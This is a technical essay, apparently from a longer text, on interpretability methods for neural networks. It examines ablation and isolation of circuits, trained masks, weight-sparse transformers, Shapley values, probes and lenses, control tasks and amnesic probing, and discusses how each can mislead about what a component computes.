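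Opposing components are common in language models. A search that maximises faithfulness will leave them out, although they affect what the model does. A search that aims for a faithfulness of exactly 1 can also mislead, because an average of 1 can come from 1.5 on half the prompts and 0.5 on the other half. KL divergence avoids both problems because it grows whenever the isolated circuit's predictions move away from the intact model's, in either direction.

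Michel, Levy and Neubig reported an early experiment on sufficiency in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?* (2019), using a transformer that translates English into French and has 16 attention heads in each attention layer. When they zeroed the encoder's 96 heads one at a time, only 8 of the removals changed translation quality significantly, and 4 of those improved it. They then zeroed all but the best head in one layer at a time, and in most layers that single head was enough. The exception was the last layer through which the decoder reads from the encoder, where keeping one head lowered BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations, by at least 13.5 points from a baseline of about 36. In BERT, a language model with 12 heads per layer, keeping only one head in any single layer lowered accuracy on a test of logical inference by no more than about one point.

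Most heads were dispensable and one per layer was usually sufficient, which suggests redundancy within layers, but there are two reasons for caution. First, the rest of the network kept running, so each head was alone only within its own layer. When Michel, Levy and Neubig pruned heads across all layers together, they could remove only about 20% from the translation model and 40% from BERT before quality clearly suffered. Keeping one head of 16 in every layer would mean removing 94%. Second, v(none) may be just as high. If the model translates just as well with all 16 heads of a layer at zero, the surviving head contributed nothing, and the result shows only that the model can do without that layer's heads.

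### What the surroundings supply

The choice of replacement value matters far more when isolating a component than when removing one. GPT-2-small has 156 attention heads and MLP blocks, so removing one puts one artificial value into the residual stream, while isolating one puts in 155. If each replacement is off by a similar amount, the combined error is about 12 times the size of a single error when the errors point in unrelated directions, and about 155 times when they all point in the same direction.

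Replacing everything else with zeros also makes the head's contribution larger after normalisation. Suppose a head writes 1 unit to the stream and everything else adds up to 7 units at right angles to it. The stream's length is then about 7.1, so the head's contribution after normalisation is 0.14. With everything else set to zero, the stream's length is 1 and the contribution rises to 1. Later layers then receive a signal about seven times as strong as the one they received from that head in training, so their response is weak evidence of what the head normally does.

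The opposite error is to leave too much in place. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, which studies a copying task in five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Each prompt contains five random words, a target word, ten distracting words, and then the first five words again. The model should continue with the target. To find a circuit, they used the algorithm from *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery*, which goes through the connections between components and discards those whose replacement hardly changes the output. A discarded connection carries the value it would have on a corrupted prompt, where five new random words replace the repeated ones.

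The corrupted prompt differs from the original only in those last five positions. Because a transformer of this type processes text from left to right, every component computes the same thing on both prompts at the first 16 of the 21 positions. The discarded connections therefore still carry correct information about the first five words, the target and the distractors, and lack only the information from the repeated words. This means the circuit still receives the results of the rest of the network's processing of most of the prompt, even though it appears to run alone.

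Bayat Makou and colleagues evaluated the circuits again with other values on the discarded connections:

| Value on the discarded connections | Models | Accuracy of the circuits |
|---|---|---|
| From the corrupted prompt | 410M and larger | 88–96% |
| Mean at each position over corrupted prompts | All five | 14–68% |
| Zero | 410M and larger | Below 0.4% |

Averaging over prompts erases the particular words at every position, including the first 16, so part of the fall from the top row to the middle one probably reflects how much the rest of the network was helping the circuit. Bayat Makou and colleagues explain the collapse under zeros differently. They say that zeroing most of the connections pushes the remaining activity into states that never arise in normal use. I would not take any single row as the circuit's standalone capability, because the top row is too generous, the bottom row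 is too harsh, and reporting only one hides a spread of almost 100 points.

*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) describes the same problem in work at OpenAI on models of Python code. In one task, the model must continue a variable's name with ".add" if the variable holds a set and with "+=" if it holds a string. Both prompts in a pair use the same variable name, so the part of the network that copies the name gives the same output on both. An experimenter who takes the activations outside the circuit from the partner prompt therefore won't notice that the circuit lacks this part. In early experiments, this method got good scores much more easily than mean ablation did, but Gao and colleagues found the resulting circuits unsatisfying.

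The surroundings can also affect whether connections appear specialised. Bayat Makou and colleagues extracted separate circuits for common and rare words, and found some connections for only one level of word frequency. With corrupted-prompt surroundings, these connections helped their own level slightly more than the others, by 1.6 to 2.9 points of accuracy. The researchers treat this advantage as an artefact of the surroundings because it disappears under zeros. I don't find that convincing for the three larger models, where the connections add at most 0.4 points at any level under zeros, which leaves little room for an advantage. With means, the advantage in those models is larger, at 4.8 to 6.9 points, although it varies too much to be statistically significant. The 160M model is better evidence for an artefact, because its connections add 12.7 points under zeros both for their own level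 and for the others.

### Cutting components or cutting connections

An experimenter can switch off the rest of the network at two levels of detail. Node ablation replaces the whole output of each component outside the circuit. Edge ablation replaces the values sent along individual connections, so a component in the circuit may send its normal output to one later component and a replacement value to all the others.

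Node ablation can keep far more connections than edge ablation. The graph that Bayat Makou and colleagues used for the 1.4B model has 80,581 connections and roughly 400 components that send output, or about 200 connections per sender. If a search selects one connection from an attention head, edge ablation keeps only that connection, while node ablation keeps all 200 or so.

To measure the effect, they tested the core of connections that the search had selected for every frequency level, with the rest of the network taking its values from corrupted prompts. In the 1.4B model, the core scored 12% when they kept only its own connections and about 97% when they kept every connection leaving its components. The gap was smallest in the 70M model, at 22 points. Under zero ablation, circuits in the models with 410M parameters or more kept 35–90% accuracy when whole components were removed and at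 most 0.5% when single connections were removed.

Bayat Makou and colleagues conclude that node ablation inflates faithfulness and that researchers should report edge ablation first. That is right for claims about wiring, such as "head 5 matters because it feeds head 9". But under zero ablation, edge ablation also puts far more zeros into the network than node ablation does, so some of the gap between 35–90% and 0.5% must come from the unnatural states already described. Node ablation is the appropriate test for measuring a component rather than its connections, because a head's output is the same vector wherever it goes, and there is no reason to object when a second component reads it.

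Their edge-level results also show that a circuit can score well without being the only one that does. They extracted three circuits for each frequency level, each from a fresh sample of prompts. In the 1.4B model, only 21–27% of the connections recurred in all three. Yet a circuit from one sample did about equally well on the test prompts of another, with an accuracy ratio between 0.990 and 1.017 across the five models. Removing any one of the 75 circuits reduced accuracy to at most 0.44%.

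Such different circuits can all be necessary because they share a core, and every removal destroys it. Removing a large set shows only that the set contains something the network needs, and running a large set alone shows only that it contains something sufficient. Neither test shows whether a particular connection belongs in the circuit. Repeated extraction helps more, since connections selected for at least three of the five conditions (four frequency levels and a mixture) closed at least 99% of the gap between the core and the full circuit in every model above 70M.

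Each circuit also outperformed 100 random sets with the same number of connections. This is a weak comparison, because randomly chosen connections seldom form a path from the input to the output, and a set without such a path cannot do anything.

### Masks found by training

Testing components one by one becomes impractical when there are millions of them. An alternative is to train a mask, which is a list of on-off switches, one per component. The network's weights stay fixed while gradient descent adjusts the switches, with a penalty for each switch that stays on. Gradient descent can't adjust a switch that is only on or off, so researchers usually let each switch take values between 0 and 1 and push it towards 0 or 1 as training goes on.

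Chang and Bergen (2025), in *Bigram Subnetworks*, used this method with individual weights as the units. They looked for the part of a language model that predicts the next token from the current one alone, which is what a simple table of word pairs, or bigrams, does. The mask covered every weight except those in the token embeddings and the normalisation layers, and training set all unselected weights to zero. The loss was

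loss = cross-entropy between bigram predictions and masked model + λ × share of weights kept

They then compared surprisals, the negative logarithms of the probabilities that the masked model and the bigram table gave to each actual token. The two sets of surprisals had a correlation above 0.95 in all eight models, the largest of which had about 1 billion parameters. The correlation stopped improving at about 10 million weights, regardless of model size. In Pythia 1B, 0.17% of the weights were enough for a correlation of 0.959, while the complete model's correlation with the bigram table was only 0.632.

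The gap between the connected and isolated scores is striking because the small part does something that the whole model visibly does not. Correlation ignores differences in scale, so a masked model whose predictions are consistently underconfident could still score well, but Chang and Bergen report similar patterns with cross-entropy.

The harder question is whether the mask found this ability or made it. Consider a component that computes

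output = 0.1·x₁ − 0.4·x₂ + 0.9·x₃ − 1.1·x₄

where each input is +1 or −1 at random, and suppose the task is to report the sign of x₁. The weights here could be random numbers. The first term is so small that it never decides the sign of the output, so the component is right exactly 50% of the time. Now switch off the last three weights. What remains is 0.1·x₁, which is right every time. No training ever taught the component this task, and the intact component cannot do it, but four switches were enough to produce a perfect score.

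A mask over a large network has far more room for this. Choosing 0.17% of roughly 800 million weights takes about 15 million bits, and training the mask sets those bits using data from the task. In that sense, the mask is a learned model that uses the existing network's weights.

The most direct control for separating the explanations is to train the same kind of mask on a network with random weights. Chang and Bergen found subnetworks with high correlations there too, particularly when they gave the random network a trained model's embeddings. The correlations were lower than after training, which suggests that training contributed something, but the trained model can't be credited with the full 0.96. The training history also supports a mixed reading. With 500,000 weights, the estimated correlation in Pythia 1B peaked at 0.949 early in training and fell to 0.919 by the end, so the bigram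 table is easier to find with the same number of weights at some stages than at others.

A further control is to remove the subnetwork from the intact network. If the mask only assembled an ability out of weights the network doesn't use, the network should still perform well without them. Chang and Bergen report that removing the bigram subnetwork severely damages language modelling, even when it contains less than 0.2% of the weights. But more of these weights lie in the first MLP block than in any other layer, so a fair comparison has to remove as many weights from each layer as the subnetwork contains there. Even then, a large drop in performance would show only that the network uses those weights, not that it uses them for bigrams.

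The coarseness of the units also matters. A mask over 144 attention heads contains at most 144 bits, so training it is much less likely to create a new ability than training a mask over 800 million weights. Instead of training a mask, Arora and colleagues ranked neurons by their estimated effect on the answer, kept the highest-ranked ones, and tested the result on prompts they had not used for the ranking.

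### Networks built for isolation

Gao and colleagues trained transformers to be easier to take apart. After every training step, they kept only the largest entries in each weight matrix and set the others to zero. In their sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. Each neuron then connects to only a few others, so isolating a group of neurons means cutting fewer connections.

They wrote 20 tasks with two possible answers each, such as closing a string with the same type of quotation mark that opened it. For each task they trained a mask to select which neurons and other small units to keep, and replaced each of the others with its mean value over the training text. They looked for the smallest circuit that reached a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.86 on the right answer. Circuits in the sparse models had about one sixteenth as many connections as those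 in ordinary models with the same general performance.

The circuit for quotation marks has 12 units and 9 connections. One neuron responds to any opening quotation mark, and another distinguishes single marks from double ones. An attention head uses the first neuron's output to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's output to the end of the string. The main parts of this circuit have 41 connections in total, and more than three quarters of them lead outside the circuit.

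Two results besides the faithfulness scores support the claim that these circuits are real. First, when Gao and colleagues removed a circuit and kept the rest of the network, the model did far worse on that circuit's task. Second, one circuit led to a correct prediction about the unpruned model. To decide how many brackets should close a list, this circuit averages a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text, so the signal should fade as the list gets longer. When given longer lists, the unpruned model did begin to close nested lists with too few brackets. There would be no reason to expect this error if the mask had merely assembled a new ability.

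Other parts of the procedure are more open to doubt. Gao and colleagues tuned the settings of the mask training separately for each model and task, with 256 pruning runs each time, so a circuit could score well by chance. The pruned circuits were often badly calibrated, so they also fitted a scale and a shift to the final logits. On a two-way choice, a shift can change which answer the circuit gives, and they say it is unclear whether this step is sound in general.

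They also report that their circuits do not pass a stricter test, causal scrubbing, which Chan and colleagues proposed in 2022. It requires that any two values of a unit that supposedly mean the same thing be interchangeable, and that the circuit still work when a unit that supposedly doesn't matter is set to any value it takes on ordinary text. The models met the first requirement on only some tasks. Mean ablation, which replaces a unit with its mean, is a much weaker version of the second requirement. In early experiments, the second requirement alone was far harder to satisfy than mean ablation.

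Gao and colleagues argue that the shortfall is not too serious, because unnatural surroundings should hurt a circuit much more often than they help it. I agree for circuits chosen by hand, but a mask is trained with the mean values in place throughout, so gradient descent will keep any combination of units that happens to work better because of them. The remedy is to evaluate the finished mask with surroundings it never trained on, such as values drawn from other texts, which is close to what causal scrubbing requires.

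Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of the same ability, so Gao and colleagues do not expect to build leading models this way.

### From isolation to removal by degrees

The isolation gain and the removal drop both measure a component's contribution, the first with none of the other components active and the second with all of them active. The contribution can vary a great deal when only some of the others are active.

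In this example, a network has four branches that together raise accuracy 40 points above guessing. The table shows how much one branch adds, depending on how many others are already active, in three cases: any one branch is enough, all four are needed, or their contributions add up.

| Other branches active | Any one suffices | All four necessary | Contributions add up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (isolation gain) | 40 | 0 | 10 |
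| 1 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 3 (removal drop) | 0 | 40 | 10 |
| Average | 10 | 10 | 10 |

The last row is the branch's Shapley value, which the economist Lloyd Shapley devised in the 1950s to divide the winnings of a group among its members. For a component i in a network of n components, it is

φ(i) = sum over all sets S without i of [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

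where |S| is the number of components in S. The fraction looks complicated, but it has a simple meaning. Switch on the components one at a time in a random order, and the fraction is the probability that exactly the members of S are on when i's turn comes. The Shapley value is therefore the average contribution of i over all possible orders.

In the redundant network with two branches, A adds 40 points if it comes first and 4 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is the average, 22. B adds 38 or 2, so its value is 20. The two values add up to 42, which is what the pair gains over guessing. The drops from removing each branch add up to 6, and the gains from running each branch alone add up to 78. The main attraction of Shapley values is that they always add up to the whole gain.

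The average also hides how much a component can do alone. In the four-branch table, a branch that can do the whole task alone and a branch that can do nothing alone both receive 10 points. In the two-branch exclusive-or network, each branch gets 25 points, just as it would if each raised accuracy by 25 points independently. A researcher who publishes Shapley values should also publish each component's contribution with all the others off and with all the others on, which requires only two extra runs per component.

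The average gives the same weight, 1/n, to every number of active other components from 0 to n − 1. Removal and isolation therefore each count for half when there are two branches, but for less than 1% with the 144 attention heads of GPT-2-small. With that many components, the average is not a compromise between the two, because nearly all of it comes from networks with anywhere from a few heads to almost all of them missing. Many of those networks are badly broken, and a score measured in them depends heavily on what replaces the missing heads.

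An exact calculation needs v(S) for every possible set of components, which takes 4 runs for two branches, 65,536 for 16 heads and about 2 × 10⁴³ for 144 heads. In practice, researchers sample random orders. Each order gives one estimate for every component and takes about n runs over the test data, so 100 orders for 144 heads take about 14,400 runs. The error shrinks only with the square root of the number of orders, and it is largest where components interact most. In the redundant network, A contributes either 40 or 4 points depending on the order, so 100 random orders still leave a standard error of 1.8 points.

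The regression that Bair and colleagues used to find arithmetic heads takes much less computation, but it switches off so few heads at a time that it stays near the removal end of the scale. It also assumes that the heads' effects add up. This assumption fails for redundant heads, so a head that could do the job alone may get an estimate close to zero.

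## Reading a component through an auxiliary head

Every isolation run sends the component's output through the network's own later layers. If those layers cannot use the output in that form, the score is low however much of the task the component has done. Suppose a component outputs two numbers. The first is always 0, and the second is +1 when the right answer is "yes" and −1 when it is "no". In the intact network, another component moves the signal from the second position to the first, so the final layer computes its logit by multiplying the first number by 3. When that other component is switched off, the logit is 0 for every input and accuracy is 50%. A new final layer that used the second number would get 100%.

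An auxiliary head is a new final layer of this kind, and it can greatly change the score of a language model's middle layers. *Variance Is Not Importance* (2026) applied the output layer of Mistral 7B about halfway through the model (after block 15), and its predictions matched the complete model's only 5.5% of the time. A copy of the output layer trained further on the vectors from block 15 matched 30.2% of the time. At block 23, training raised agreement from 19.6% to 40.4%. Even the higher figures are probably too low, because each copy has about 130 million weights and was trained on only 8,000 tokens.

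### Attaching and training a head

The simplest head is a linear classifier. If h is the component's output, the head computes

p = softmax(W·h + b)

where softmax turns a list of scores into probabilities, and training adjusts only W and b. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, compared such heads to thermometers that take a network's temperature in many places without affecting it. Training a linear head has no local minima to get stuck in, so a poor score usually reflects the features and not an unlucky training run.

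In a transformer, the head should read the component's own output before the network adds it to the residual stream, because the stream also contains the outputs of earlier components. The head also has to be small relative to its training data. Early layers of image networks can output hundreds of thousands of numbers per image, and a head with that many inputs can memorise its training images. Alain and Bengio therefore averaged each channel over the image in one network and kept 1,000 randomly chosen features in another. *Why should we add early exits to neural networks?* (Scardapane, Scarpiniti and colleagues, 2020) describes heads with one or two hidden layers, which are also common but can do more of the task themselves.

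If the component is frozen, the experimenter can run it once on each example, save its outputs and train the head on the saved files. For ResNet-50, an image classifier, this let Alain and Bengio process about 6,000 examples a second instead of 100. The head needs one set of examples for training, a second for choosing its settings and a third for the final score. Ideally, the component should not have trained on any of them. If it has memorised the labels of its own training images, its features will look better on those images than on new ones.

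Alain and Bengio attached linear heads along ResNet-50 and found that the heads' error fell from 94% after the first block to 31% after the last. Each layer receives only the previous layer's output, so it cannot contain more information about the label than that output did. The fall therefore measures how far the network has put the information into a form that a weighted sum can use. Part of the fall might come from the averaging, which left 256 features at the first block and 2,048 at the last. But the error still fell from 77% to 51% across six consecutive blocks with 1,024 features each, so the number of features can't explain the whole trend.

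### Lenses

When Mistral's own output layer reads a middle layer without further training, interpretability researchers call it the logit lens, a method that a blogger known as nostalgebraist introduced in 2020. The tuned lens, which Belrose and colleagues proposed in 2023, first passes the vector through a trained map. Write s for the residual stream after some layer, norm for the final normalisation and U for the matrix that produces the logits:

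- logit lens = softmax(U · norm(s))
- tuned lens = softmax(U · norm(A·s + b))

The logit lens can work because every layer adds to the same stream, so a middle layer may already have added part of the answer in directions that U decodes. The tuned lens learns a separate A and b for each layer, which corrects for layers that add it in other directions.

*Not All Drift Is a Mechanism* (2026) describes a method similar to the tuned lens. The method stops a language model after block 20, uses a trained map to predict what the stream would contain after block 25, and passes the prediction to the model's own output layer. On one task, this shortened model scored 0.618 and the complete model 0.619, so a map of this kind can replace the last five blocks on this task with almost no loss in score. This doesn't establish that the model had finished the task by the end of block 20, because the map has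 5.3 million weights of its own and may be performing part of the task itself.

A tuned lens is also trained to imitate the full model's predictions, including its mistakes, so it measures how early the model's eventual answer becomes readable. A head trained on the correct answers may be more accurate than the lens, or even than the full model.

### Frozen and joint training

So far the component has stayed fixed while the head learned. Many engineers instead train heads together with the network, with a loss such as

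L = L_final + α · L_head

where α sets the weight of the head. Let θ stand for the component's weights. Then

dL/dθ = dL_final/dθ + α · (dL_head/dh) · (dh/dθ)

Because of the second term, the head's errors change the component, so the finished head scores a component that its own training has altered. A stop-gradient prevents this by passing h to the head unchanged but setting the derivative of that operation to zero during backpropagation, which removes the second term. The head's own weights still receive their gradient, so the head learns normally. Training the head after freezing the network also prevents it from changing the component.

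The second term can repair the fault that the head was meant to detect. In the earlier example of two branches that add their logits, when A has reached 4 and B is still at 0, the joint loss sends B a signal of size 0.018. Suppose B also has a head that turns its logit directly into a probability, with α = 0.3, the weight used in Inception, an early image classifier with auxiliary heads. B's own prediction is still 0.5, so the head adds 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15, which makes the total signal about nine times as large. B may then learn the task. An engineer who saw its good score would report that the branch works, although it would have stayed idle in the network without heads.

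For this reason, if the question is what an existing network has learned, per-branch heads should read frozen features, as they did in the heart-sound study. A weak per-branch score can also mean that each branch handles only part of the task. In *You Only Look Once at Anytime (AnytimeYOLO)*, Kuhse, Buschjäger and colleagues (2025) worked with an object detector that processes images at three resolutions to find objects of different sizes, and found that its performance drops drastically unless it uses all three to predict.

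### What joint heads do to the rest of the network

Early-exit networks provide the best evidence on how heads change a network. They have heads at several depths and can stop at the first one that is confident enough, which saves computation on easy inputs. *How to Train Your Multi-Exit Model?* (Kubaty, Wójcik et al., 2024) compares three ways of training them. Frozen training adds the heads to a finished network, joint training trains the network and heads together from the start, and mixed training trains the network alone first and then continues with the heads attached. Each cell gives two accuracies, for average computation budgets of 25% and 100% of the original network's.

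| Accuracy (%) at 25% / 100% of the computation | Frozen | Joint | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small vision transformer, ImageNet | 10.2 / 71.6 | 36.4 / 68.4 | 35.9 / 71.2 |
| Small vision transformer, CIFAR-100 | 28.3 / 64.0 | 40.9 / 66.5 | 41.7 / 70.3 |
| Pretrained BERT, newsgroup posts | 68.5 / 85.7 | 84.2 / 84.4 | 85.0 / 85.3 |

These scores are for a system of exits rather than single heads, but the first figure in each cell depends mainly on the early exits. On ImageNet, a large image collection, joint training more than triples that figure. Early layers can evidently learn much more about the task than they do in an ordinary network. A frozen head measures what the layers learned in training, which can be far less than they are capable of learning.

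Heads can lower or raise the complete network's accuracy. Joint training lowered it by 3.2 points on ImageNet at the full budget but raised it by 2.5 on CIFAR-100, a much smaller dataset. Dataset size alone doesn't explain the difference. When Kubaty and colleagues jointly fine-tuned a larger vision transformer that had already trained on ImageNet, it scored 2.1 points lower on CIFAR-100 than when they added frozen heads instead. The extra losses probably help a network that the final loss alone trains badly and hinder one that is already good.

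In another test, Kubaty and colleagues matched equivalent neurons in differently trained networks and blended their weights. Blends of the frozen and mixed networks kept a low loss, but blends with the joint network did not. Readings from a head trained jointly from the start therefore apply to a network substantially different from the original, while mixed training keeps the network closer to it.

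Recent work mostly finds that training with auxiliary heads has modest effects on the final output. *A Survey of Early Exit Deep Neural Networks in NLP* (2025) says that training the shared layers for several exits generally lowers the last layer's performance, and *Balancing Stability and Plasticity in Sequentially Trained Early-Exiting Neural Networks* (2026) attributes the weakness of joint training to a compromise among the exits. In the detector that Kuhse and colleagues studied, the final score was 67.6 without early exits and between 66.6 and 67.5 in four versions with them. *FlexEE* (2026) reports that supervising several layers of two Llama models made their middle layers far easier to read but left final-layer performance nearly unchanged. An unchanged final score is therefore no evidence that a head left the components unchanged.

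*Telescopic Language Models* (2026) tests how much a better readout can achieve without changing the layers, using models cut off at an early layer. Retraining only the head of such a model recovers part of the loss, but the model is still about six times worse than one whose layers were trained to be cut off.

### A head that learns the task itself

A larger head usually scores higher, but the improvement may come from the head rather than the component. For example, suppose the task is to decide whether two input bits differ, and the component only copies them. A linear head on its output gets 50%, while a head with one hidden layer can get 100% by doing the comparison itself.

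Li and Zhu (2026), in *ACL*, report that adding a small attention layer to each auxiliary head on BERT improves the scores of the middle layers. Such a head can combine information from different words, which is a large part of what BERT's own layers do. Kubaty and colleagues found that the largest of three heads raised accuracy at a quarter of the computation from 26.4% to 34.0% on a frozen vision transformer, but only from 44.0% to 44.6% after mixed training. The larger head seems to have done work that the layers could do themselves once training could change them.

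Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to see how much a head can learn by itself. They used ELMo, a language model from 2018 that gives each word a vector that depends on its context, and trained heads to name each word's part of speech from 45 possible tags. For the control task, they gave every distinct word a random tag, the same wherever the word appeared. Knowledge of grammar is useless here, so the head has to recognise each word and memorise its tag. Then

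selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

| Head on ELMo's first layer | Part of speech (%) | Control (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One much smaller hidden layer | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The first two heads are almost equally accurate, but the larger one can memorise nearly any labelling of the words, so its accuracy is much weaker evidence about ELMo. Shrinking the hidden layer improved selectivity with almost no loss of accuracy, while dropout, the most popular way of restraining such heads, did not reliably help. On the harder task of finding the word that each word depends on grammatically, a head with a hidden layer beat the simplest head by 92.3% to 89.0%, but the head with the hidden layer also scored 93.0% on random labels. We can't tell from this whether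 the extra 3.3 points came from information in ELMo or from what the head learned in training.

The large head's errors hint at what it computes itself. It often labelled "Systems" in a company name like "Environmental Systems Co." as a plural proper noun, a mistake the linear head made much less often. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the larger head found signs of a plural and signs of a name separately and combined them, which ELMo had not done.

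### Untrained networks and other baselines

Control tasks change the labels, whereas the heart-sound study kept the labels and replaced the trained component with an untrained copy. Alain and Bengio ran the same kind of check on a small network for handwritten digits. A linear head had an error rate of 8% on the raw pixels and only 2% on the untrained layers, so a probe accuracy of 98% would have been no evidence that the network had learned anything.

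The two checks can lead to different conclusions. Hewitt and Liang used linear heads to compare ELMo's layers with an untrained network that received the same word vectors.

| Source of the features | Part of speech (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | 96.3 | 20.6 |
| ELMo, first layer | 97.2 | 26.0 |
| ELMo, second layer | 96.6 | 31.4 |

Heads on the second layer are only 0.3 points more accurate than heads on random weights, but they have the highest selectivity of the three. Hewitt and Liang conclude that these heads cannot rely on word identity as easily, so they must use information that ELMo computes from context. This explanation is plausible, but selectivity also rises when a layer simply discards word identity. The second layer is more selective than the first but less accurate on the real task, so selectivity cannot measure how much grammatical information a layer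 contains.

High selectivity does not by itself show that a component learned to encode a property. The untrained network had a selectivity of 20.6, and much of the information was in the word vectors before the component received them. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability, states that high selectivity indicates that the features really encode the property, which is too strong as a claim about what the component learned. The review is better on low selectivity, which it says leaves open whether the head has exploited irrelevant features.

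*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the control task. It replaces the separate classifier with a prompt to a language model. This method scored 74.5% on random tags, only 19.8 points below its score on real ones. That made it the worst method in the comparison by selectivity, but a different test in the same paper pointed to the opposite conclusion. The problem is the assumption that the features cannot contain random labels. A random tag depends on the word, so features that clearly identify the word make the tag easy to learn. The control score therefore partly reflects what the component encodes.

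A control is most useful when it targets a specific shortcut. The probes in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) read internal states recorded while a model writes out its reasoning, and predict whether patching a state will recover the right answer. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position. One control therefore shuffles the success labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes on the main layers outscore this control, by an average of 0.28 AUC in a Llama model and 0.26 in a Qwen model, so position alone does not explain their scores.

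### Counting the effort of learning

Two heads can end with the same accuracy after very different amounts of learning. Voita and Titov proposed in 2020 to measure this with description length, the number of bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who already has the component's outputs. In one version, the sender transmits the first block of labels without any help, and both sides train the same head on it. The head's predictions then shorten the next block, both sides retrain on everything so far, and so on. With K equally likely labels,

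description length = (size of first block) × log₂K + sum of the head's losses, in bits, on each new block

Take 800 yes-or-no labels, which need 800 bits without a head, and two components whose heads end up equally good.

| Labels | Loss per label, component P (bits) | Loss per label, component Q (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 101–200 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| 201–400 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 401–800 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
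| Total bits | 250 | 390 |

The final losses are equal, but a head can learn to extract the answer from P with 100 examples, and it can't from Q. Hewitt and Liang saw a similar difference between tasks. Cutting the training data made their part-of-speech heads more selective, because a head needs fewer examples to learn a general rule than to memorise a tag for every word. Description length still depends on the design of the head and the order of the data, so it shows the head's contribution but doesn't remove it.

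### Information that the network does not use

If a good head cannot predict a property from a component's output, the rest of the network probably cannot get it from that output either. Alain and Bengio trained a 128-layer network to classify digits, with a shortcut around the first half of the layers. The network learned the task, but probes detected no useful signal passing through the bypassed half, so the final layers could not have relied on that half.

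The reverse inference fails, since a head may read something that no later layer reads. Elazar and colleagues tested for this in 2021 with a method they called amnesic probing. Let v be the direction, with length 1, along which a linear head reads the property. The experimenter replaces the output h with

h′ = h − (v·h)·v

which deletes that direction and keeps the rest. A second head may find the property along another direction, so the experimenter repeats the step until a linear head does no better than guessing. The drop in the network's performance then estimates how far the network used the property. A comparison run deletes equally many random directions. In BERT, Elazar and colleagues found that how well a probe could read a grammatical property did not predict how much its deletion harmed the model's ability to fill in missing words.

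This is a good reason not to say that a model "uses" whatever a probe can read. But amnesic probing is a form of ablation, so the replacement value and self-repair can distort its results too. Deleting a property also removes anything correlated with it, and a linear method can leave traces that later layers can read. A small drop in performance therefore does not prove that the network ignored the property.

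Defenders of probing reply that probes were only meant to answer a narrower question, which is whether information about some factor is present in a part of the model, as Alain and Bengio put it. Pimentel and colleagues also argued in 2020 that researchers who want to know how much information is present should use the most accurate head they can find, because a weaker one only underestimates it. They are right about measuring information, but their argument doesn't carry over to measuring a component's capability. The raw input contains at least as much information about the answer as any component that processes it, so with a powerful enough head, a component that copies its input would always do at least as well as one that solves the task.

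The first reply is stronger when we are measuring standalone capability, because a component can have that capability even if nothing else in the network uses its result. If no other component in the opening example moved the signal from the second number to the first, amnesic probing would show that deleting the signal doesn't hurt the network's performance, even though the component had worked out the answer to every question.

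## Shared internal pathways as a confound

A head can also read the right answer from the output of a component that did nothing to compute it. Components pass information to one another through shared pathways such as the residual stream, so one component's score may reflect what another component computed.

Take the exclusive-or task again, with input bits p and q, and call the component under study C. An earlier component U or a later component D might compare the bits instead of C. The complete network answers every question correctly in each of these arrangements:

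```
Answer already in C's input     (p, q) → U → output,   U → C → output
C only forwards the answer      (p, q) → U → C → output
A later component computes it   (p, q) → C → D → output
C computes it                   (p, q) → C → output
```

On the top line, U writes the answer to the residual stream, where the output layer reads it, and C only adds a second copy. When C just forwards the answer, U has no other route to the output. When a later component, D, computes the answer, C copies the two bits and D compares them.

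An isolation run can be strict, ablating everything except C, or loose, leaving U and D running and cutting only the routes around C.

| Arrangement | Removal drop of C (points) | Strict isolation (%) | Loose isolation (%) | Linear head on C (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer already in C's input | 0 | 50 | 100 | 100 |
| C only forwards the answer | 50 | 50 | 100 | 100 |
| A later component computes it | 50 | 50 | 100 | 50 |
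| C computes it | 50 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The loose run gives the same score in every case, so it cannot show which component compares the bits. Only the strict run identifies the case in which C compares them. Loose runs are common. For example, Arora and colleagues left all the attention layers on when they isolated their 200 neurons.

A linear head trained on C's output can read the answer there no matter which component computed it. Training the same kind of head on C's input is a quick control. That head scores 100% if U has already computed the answer and 50% if C still has to compute it.

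The strict run underestimates a component that needs input from another. For example, a component that looks up facts can do nothing until another component supplies what to look up. In isolation, it scores no better than a component that only forwards answers, even though it does an essential part of the task.

### Relay and recombination

*Does the Workspace Do the Work?* (He and Wu, 2026) introduces a test that separates these two kinds of component. The paper studies networks whose modules exchange messages through a shared channel called a workspace. The workspace idea comes from global workspace theory, which holds that information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it to specialised processes that use it. A network can have such a channel without using it as the theory describes.

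In He and Wu's example, one module, the source, stores who holds each object. Another, the receiver, stores where each person is and must answer the question "Where is the football?" The source may send the holder's name, which the receiver then looks up in its own memory. He and Wu call this recombination. Alternatively, the source may have already worked out the location, and the receiver only forwards it. They call this relay. In both cases, removing the source, the channel or the receiver breaks the network.

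To tell relay from recombination, the experimenter runs the network on one input but replaces the source's message with its message from another input, the donor. Suppose Jeff holds the football in the original input, where his location is the room and Bill's is the hospital. In the donor input the holder is Bill, and his location is the kitchen.

| What the receiver does with the donor's message | Its answer |
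|---|---|
| Ignores it | Room, where the original input puts Jeff |
| Forwards the answer in it | Kitchen, the right answer for the donor input |
| Looks up the name in it | Hospital, where the receiver's own memory puts Bill |

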